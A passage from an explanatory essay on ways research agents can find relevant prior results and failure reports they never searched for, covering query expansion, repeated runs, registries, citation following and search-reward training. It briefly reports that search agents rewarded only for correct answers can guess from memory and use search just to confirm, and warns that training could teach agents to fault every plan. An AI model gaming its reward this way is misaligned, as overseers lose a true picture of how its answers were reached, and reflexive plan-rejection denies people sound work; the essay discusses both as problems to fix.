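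The librarians covered general methods of safety training, methods for the particular problem, the causes and measurement of the problem, and recent related work. None was assigned to collect failed approaches. Some negative results may have entered the survey anyway, because each entry was meant to explain when a method would or would not help, and one librarian looked for pitfalls in the usual measurements. The agents also shared results on a forum, so they could learn from each other's failures during a run. Chen and colleagues did not measure whether the agents missed relevant negative results from outside the run.

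The researchers reran the sycophancy task with parts of the system removed. They scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect performance it closed. Removing the survey lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%, while removing internet access made no detectable difference. This fits the idea that records help most when the agent receives them without having to ask. But each figure comes from a single run, and the survey may have left little for the agents' own searches to add.

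The agents' proposals mostly followed the dominant literature. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach built on a 2023 paper. On power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer one answer over another. The agents may have sensibly chosen methods that work, and on two other problems they changed approach when a different one scored better.

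Chen and colleagues also ran two agents that could use an idea only if a language model rated it as novel enough. The best methods from these runs scored at least as well on the benchmarks as those from runs without this requirement. In a separate test of behaviour in conversation, a novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. The agents had therefore missed at least one good approach by default, though this does not show that a record of it existed.

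Missing a record of failure may not have slowed these agents much. They could train a model with a new method in about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and each run scored roughly 150 methods, so repeating a failed experiment wasted little time. But a quick experiment can replace a record only if it would reveal the failure. The detector with 20 latents passes a test on familiar prompts, so that test would not reveal its failure. Chen and colleagues guarded against this problem with a benchmark that the agents never saw. The agent with the sparse autoencoder would have to think of a similar safeguard itself, unless it had read the DeepMind report.

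## Ways to bring up records the agent did not ask for

The agent planning a sparse autoencoder detector could miss the Google DeepMind report because it never writes a query that would find it. A developer can have the agent write many more queries, one of which may find the report. The system can also search with text the agent has already written, such as its plan, or compare the plan with stored results without waiting for a query. Most of these methods take little compute, but researchers have tested few of them on finding records an agent did not ask for.

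### Varying the query

The novelty agent in *Rethinking the AI Scientist* breaks a research question into an intervention, a target, a measured outcome and an organism. A language model lists synonyms for each part, and the agent pairs each name for the intervention with each name for the target. Five names for each would give 25 queries, or 175 searches if the agent sent every query to all seven databases that the system's literature agent uses. The novelty agent also runs a similarity search over a local store of papers to catch work that uses non-standard terms.

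These extra queries address vocabulary mismatch, where relevant articles use different terms from the original query. An agent that already suspected fish oil might help in Raynaud's disease would also search for "omega-3" and "digital vasospasm", and could find articles that a single query missed. But no synonym for Raynaud's disease or its usual treatments leads to fish oil, so the extra queries don't help an agent that doesn't already suspect the link.

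The agent's next step, a filter, could undo some of the gain. It sorts papers by whether their titles and abstracts contain names for the intervention and the target, and labels those with neither as irrelevant. A language model can correct these labels, but only for the highest-scoring papers. The filter might therefore drop a paper that the similarity search found, because the paper uses unusual terms. The team benchmarked only the system's data analysis agent, so there are no figures for how often this happens or how much the extra queries add.

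A more general method, RAG-Fusion, has a language model write several versions of a query and merges the results. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) notes that this broadens the search but requires more model calls. The merging formula usually gives a paper 1/(60 + r) points for each list in which it has rank r. A paper that comes first in one list and is missing from the others gets 1/61, or 0.016 points. A paper that comes 20th in two lists gets 2/80, or 0.025, and ranks higher. This suits a searcher who wants the papers that most versions return, but a record the agent did not ask for may appear only in the results for one unusual version, so keeping the top few papers from every list would be safer.

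Step-back prompting adds a more abstract version of the question and searches with both. An agent that thinks of its plan as content moderation might then also search for "testing a detector on unfamiliar data", which is closer to what the DeepMind report is about. But more queries don't always help. Kim and colleagues found that expanding or splitting the questions made little difference.

### Why runs of one model share blind spots

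Running the whole agent several times should give more variety, because each run can go in a different direction. In *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents*, Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2026) ran an agent with a Qwen3 model ten times on each of 20 questions and compared the sources it cited. The agent scored 0.62 on a scale where 0 means that every run cited the same sources and 1 means that no two runs shared any. At that score, two runs that each cited ten sources would share about four.

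Repeated runs bring up new sources, but these may all come from the same part of the literature. Every run uses the same weights, and random sampling mostly picks words that those weights already make fairly likely. Suppose the necessary search term has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in any query. A hundred runs of 40 queries each would have a 33% chance of producing it at least once. A different model that used the term in one query out of 20 would have a 90% chance of producing it within 45 queries.

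Zhai and colleagues narrowed their agent's queries to make its runs agree more. The agent wrote several sets of queries and kept only those that appeared in every set. Accuracy rose from 24% to 32%, but on only 20 questions. The filter added nothing when they combined it with other changes that had already raised accuracy to 36%. Dropping unusual queries may be sensible when a question has one answer. To find records it did not ask for, an agent should probably keep the unusual queries too, since the useful one could be a query that only a single run produced. Zhai and colleagues did not measure recall, so their experiment does not show what the discarded queries would have found.

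Different models may also produce ideas that are too similar. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that models give similar answers to open-ended requests, whether the answers come from one model asked repeatedly or from several models. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors involving time, and the answers formed just two main clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes this. Its reproduction with 15 models found more than two clusters for each of 12 topics, and it argues that the original comparison was not strict enough to show that the ideas themselves had converged. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found that models' answers formed dense groups in several languages while human answers were spread thinly, but its plots pool the answers to 30 prompts, so they show little about the variety of answers to any one prompt.

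These three papers are about open-ended writing, not search queries. A better reason to use different models is that, on the Erdős problems, Aletheia found published solutions that GPT-5 had apparently missed.

In *MERGE* (2026), several models rewrite the same query with synonyms and related concepts, and another model combines their versions into a single query for BM25. This takes fewer searches than running each version separately, but one model's unusual term then competes with all the other terms in a single ranking.

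Separate searches avoid that competition but cost more. *pAI/MSc* (Abdelmoneum, Beneventano and Poggio, 2026) describes a research system in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can each do the literature review alone before they criticise one another's drafts. A run in this mode costs $50–200, compared with $10–40 for the basic version that produces a PDF. The developers noticed that agents working on theory and on experiments inherited each other's blind spots when they shared too much context too early. This is an engineering observation rather than an experimental result, but it suggests that models should finish searching before they see one another's results.

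### Searching without a well-chosen query

The system can submit the agent's whole plan as a search query, because a plan already contains many of the words a good query would need. This takes only one search per plan, so the system can do it every time, even when the agent would not have searched. For the sparse autoencoder detector, the search would probably find the DeepMind report.

*ScholarCatalyst* uses project descriptions as queries, and these are similar to such a plan. They are about 130 tokens long (tokens are short pieces of text, often words) for a central question and about 60 for a question about one subfield. General-purpose embedding retrievers placed up to 39% of the credited papers in the top 20 results for central questions and up to 51% for subfield questions. Retrievers trained on scientific documents did worse, by at least 16 points on the central questions.

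Kim and colleagues' method of building the benchmark provides better evidence about records nobody asked for. They used the questions to search for papers that the finished projects had not cited, had a model rerank the results, and asked each project's authors whether any of the papers could have helped. Uncited papers made up 43.6% of those the authors credited for the subfield questions, and authors could credit papers they had not encountered during the project. A search with the whole question can evidently turn up useful records that a specialist never used. The 51% is probably too high, though, because an uncited paper generally entered the answer key only if a similar search had already found it.

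Embedding search on a long plan can also miss records relevant to its riskiest part, as happened with the spliced contributions in the audit of novelty checks. To reduce this problem, the system could also search separately for each important choice in the plan, such as the method, the training data and the comparison.

An agent can also search without a good query by following citations. Sahu and colleagues recovered most references by following bibliographies back to older papers, but they had to collect thousands of candidates to do it. For finding failed approaches, following citations forward to later papers is probably more useful, because a paper reporting that a method failed normally cites the paper that introduced it. The agent could list everything that cites the original paper and read the abstracts.

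The literature agent in *pAI/MSc* can follow citations, but its developers give no figures for how much this helps. The paper behind Erdős Problem 339 has about 700 citations, so at 200 tokens per abstract, a model could read the abstracts of all the citing papers in 140,000 tokens. A popular method may have many thousands of citations, however, and a citation database may not include informal notes like DeepMind's.

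**Shared benchmarks.** An agent can also search by dataset name. *ScholarPeer* (Goyal, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated reviewer with a "baseline scout", which searches for the best methods on the benchmarks a paper uses. The scout can find a rival method even if the paper describes the problem in different words. For example, an agent reviewing work on sparse autoencoders might find linear probes by searching for the jailbreak dataset used to test both.

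A full ScholarPeer review costs about $1.20 and takes about ten minutes. Goyal and colleagues had a language model compare ScholarPeer's reviews of 1,786 conference submissions with those of a single Gemini 3.1 Pro agent with search, and it preferred ScholarPeer's overall in 70% of cases. This measures review quality, not how many missing comparisons the scout found. They also limit the literature search to leading conferences and preprints, which would exclude informal reports of failure.

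**Subject headings.** Libraries and databases also group records by subject. Mathematical papers carry classification codes, and medical articles carry standard subject headings, so an agent can list everything under a heading whatever terms the authors used. The agent still has to choose the heading, and if it starts from Raynaud's disease alone, it will mostly find more articles on that disease. But it could then search the other headings on those articles. If one were "blood viscosity", the articles under it might include some on fish oil.

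This approach could reach the fish oil articles without anybody suspecting fish oil, but it would require a lot of reading. If 191,000 papers were spread evenly over 40 headings, each heading would hold nearly 4,800 papers, or almost a million tokens of abstracts. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how well research agents browse this way.

### Assuming that the idea is already known

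The literature agent in *pAI/MSc* assumes that the project's central claim is already known and looks for the evidence. It then labels the claim open, partly known, known, or equivalent to a known result. If the label is known or equivalent, the system has to reformulate the contribution or show that the earlier result does not cover it. The "equivalent" label is useful because it prompts the agent to look for the same result in another form, such as the theorem about subharmonic functions that solved Problem 515.

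In an ordinary check, the agent can stop after an empty search and call the idea new. Under this assumption, an empty search gives it a reason to try other terms and fields. The method therefore mainly affects whether the agent searches and when it stops, but does not supply a term or concept the agent lacks.

No test has yet shown whether the assumption helps. Abdelmoneum and colleagues leave evaluating their system to later work, and they say that judging novelty still needs a person. They do not give a separate cost for the check, though the lightest version of the whole system costs $2–10 per run. The closest evidence comes from Gupta and Pruthi, whose experts presumed that proposals were plagiarised and found a source that earlier reviewers had missed.

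A direct test would give one model the same ideas and the same complete index twice, telling it only once to assume that each idea has a source. The test should include new ideas as well as disguised old ones, because a model told that a source exists may accept a paper that is merely similar. Some novelty checks already reject new ideas far too readily.

For a plan like the sparse autoencoder detector, the developer might get better results by telling the agent to assume that somebody has tried the plan and that it failed, and to find the report. The agent would then search for a record of failure, which it would otherwise have no reason to seek, rather than for earlier successes.

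### Comparing every plan with a registry

Automatic matching brings up past records without the agent having to search for them. Researchers keep a registry of results and failures, and the system compares every new plan with it. The system then returns the entries that bear on the plan and explains why each one applies. This could help even when the agent does not suspect a problem or know the relevant concept.

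In the simplest version, a model reads the entire registry along with each plan. With 3,000 entries of 200 tokens each, that is 600,000 tokens per plan. Prices differ greatly between models, so the table uses $3 per million input tokens as an example. The last column gives the cost for 150 plans, roughly the number of methods that Anthropic's automated researchers scored in one run.

| Entries in the registry | Tokens read per plan | Cost per plan | Cost for 150 plans |
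|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 600,000 | $1.80 | $270 |
| 30,000 | 6 million | $18 | $2,700 |
| 191,000 | 38 million | $115 | about $17,000 |
| 3 million | 600 million | $1,800 | $270,000 |

The third row is the size of the paper collection that Kim and colleagues search, and the last is roughly the size of the preprint server that collection draws on. Reading 3,000 entries adds little to the $10–40 cost of a basic *pAI/MSc* run, but reading 30,000 costs about as much as the run itself. A cheaper model or a discount for reading the same text repeatedly allows more entries for the same money, but the cost still grows in proportion to both the number of entries and the number of plans.

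A model can also miss entries in the middle of a long input. To reduce this risk, the system could split 3,000 entries into 12 batches of 250 and have the model read each batch separately with a copy of the plan. If the plan is 1,000 tokens long, the 12 copies total only 12,000 tokens.

An embedding search could first cut the registry to the 300 entries most similar to the plan and reduce the cost to 18 cents. But it could miss useful records that don't resemble the plan, which is the problem full reading was meant to avoid. Alternatively, when somebody adds an entry, a model could list the plans it should affect, in the terms of several fields, and the system could match new plans against that list. This resembles Furnas and colleagues' recommendation to store many alternative names, and the model would do this work once per entry instead of once per plan.

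False alarms could limit the method before cost does. Suppose five of 3,000 entries are relevant, and the model flags four of them along with 2% of the others. The agent gets four correct flags and about 60 false alarms, so only 6% of the flags are right. If the model flags 0.1% of the irrelevant entries instead, there are three false alarms and 57% of the flags are right. With 30,000 entries and the same five relevant ones, the 0.1% rate would produce 30 false alarms.

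A second reading can remove some of the false alarms. Reading all 64 flagged records in full, at 5,000 tokens each, adds 320,000 tokens, about half as many as the original reading used. The remaining false alarms take time to examine, and an agent that gets mostly useless warnings may start to dismiss the useful ones. If warnings are treated as vetoes, the agent may also abandon a sound plan because a similar one failed under different conditions. It would be better to present the match as a question to answer before the experiment, such as whether the detector beats a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts.

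There seems to be no published test of a research agent with such a registry. The nearest case is the survey that Anthropic's agents received before each project. It seemed to help in a comparison of single runs. A registry can match only failures that somebody has entered, so it depends on researchers reporting more failures than they do now.

### What broader results did to people's beliefs

Showing an agent a record helps only if the agent takes it into account. The most relevant experiments are on people. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants. People's search terms leaned slightly towards what they already believed about topics such as caffeine, nuclear energy and crime, and the results helped to maintain those beliefs. Few people said they had searched to confirm a belief (8%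 in the study where participants chose a food or drink to look up).

In a study of 130 people, searching a second time showed no sign of weakening the correlation between initial and final beliefs. The correlation was 0.73 after a second search and 0.58 after one, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Leung and Urminsky then tried making people aware of the problem. They assigned 431 people to search for either the health benefits or the health risks of caffeine. Some first considered how the opposite search might have changed their beliefs, while the others considered this only afterwards. Without the early prompt, the beliefs of the benefits and risks groups ended 1.67 points apart on a seven-point scale. The early prompt cut that gap roughly in half, to 0.87 points, which is still substantial. Participants had to use the assigned search term, so the study does not show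 whether the prompt would have led them to search differently.

Broader results also changed beliefs. In one study, 193 people searched for caffeine's health effects in their own words. Half saw the usual ten results, and the others saw a list that alternated between those and results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". Average belief was 4.22 with the usual list and 4.72 with the mixed one. In another study, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities, and instructing the chatbot to give a balanced answer raised the average from 3.40 to 3.98. Neither study found a significant difference in how useful or relevant people thought the results were.

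Leung and Urminsky conclude that changing the search system works better than prompting the user. That is plausible, but these studies tested the two approaches separately, and the prompt moved each caffeine group by 0.40 points, not much less than the mixed list did. The studies also measured whether beliefs changed, not whether they became more accurate.

The alternating list would be easy to adapt for agents. Half of the results could come from the agent's query and half from an automatic one, such as "problems with" the method or the method "compared with a simple baseline". The caffeine experimenters knew in advance which side of the question a narrow search left out, whereas the automatic query for a research plan would be general. It would have a fair chance of finding a known weakness in the plan, but it would not have suggested fish oil to a Raynaud's specialist.

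Some evidence suggests that agents respond to broader material. Wang and colleagues had models generate research ideas from different sets of retrieved papers. Ideas based on a single set were 5.6% to 17.9% less diverse than ideas generated without any literature, but across several sets, four of the five retrieval methods raised overall diversity by 10.2% to 18.1%. This shows that varied papers can broaden what models propose, but not that they can make an agent give up a plan that will fail.

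Prompting people has a weak effect, but this may not carry over to agents, since instructing agents such as GPT-5.6 Sol to look for counter-evidence worked well. Developers therefore have good reason to try both an instruction and broader search results, though broader results may do little for models that misjudge opposing documents even after opening them.

### Rewarding queries that build on evidence

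Developers can also train agents to search differently. Many search agents learn from a reward for a correct final answer. As Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Information Policy Optimization for Search Agents*, point out, an agent can earn that reward by guessing from memory and using search only to confirm the guess. Their method adds a reward for reasoning and queries that depend on the latest search results:

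s = (1/m) × [log p(a | h, E) − log p(a | h, E hidden)]

Here a is the agent's next piece of reasoning and its next query, m is their length in tokens, E is the latest results, and h is everything before them. To calculate the second term, the researchers block the model from using E and keep everything else the same. If a token has a probability of 0.4 with the results and 0.1 without them, it adds log 4, or about 1.39, to the sum. A token that is equally likely either way adds nothing.

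This deals with the main weakness of the term adoption rate, which counts a word found in the results even if the model would have written it anyway. Guo and colleagues report that the training made agents rely less on guesses from memory, and that it beat earlier methods on most of seven question-answering benchmarks. The training needs no human labels for individual steps.

The reward measures how much a query depends on evidence, not whether that evidence is useful. A query that repeats a name from an unhelpful document could score highly, though the reward for a correct answer should discourage this. A good query based on the model's own knowledge could score close to zero, and the step that solved Problem 515, from Erdős's integral to subharmonic functions, might be an example. Because the training compares each score with the average over a group of runs, a score near zero can count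 against the query. This kind of training may therefore make agents follow their results more closely but discourage some of the queries that would lead them to another field.

Other methods reward what a search finds. *QREF* (2026) trains a model to rewrite an agent's queries. It rewards rewritten queries for finding necessary evidence that the agent's own queries missed and penalizes them for missing evidence that the originals found. The training took about five hours on eight GPUs. *EG-GRPO* (2026) divides the evidence for each question into small claims and rewards only the first search that retrieves each claim.

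*Search-G1* (2026) considers whether the agent needed to search and whether its answer relied on what it found. *SmartSearch* (2026) rewards the quality of individual queries and reports an improvement of more than 7% over other methods that reward intermediate steps. The benefit also carried over from a local collection to web search.

All this training starts with a question, and usually with a known answer. It can teach an agent to look for the rest of the evidence, but it gives no practice in noticing that a plan raises a question nobody has asked. To train that skill, developers would need plans paired with records that should change them. They could take projects that researchers planned before a failure became public, add the later report to the search index, and reward the agent for finding it and revising the plan. The training set would also need sound plans with no such record,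 and a penalty for abandoning them, or the agent could learn to find fault with every plan.
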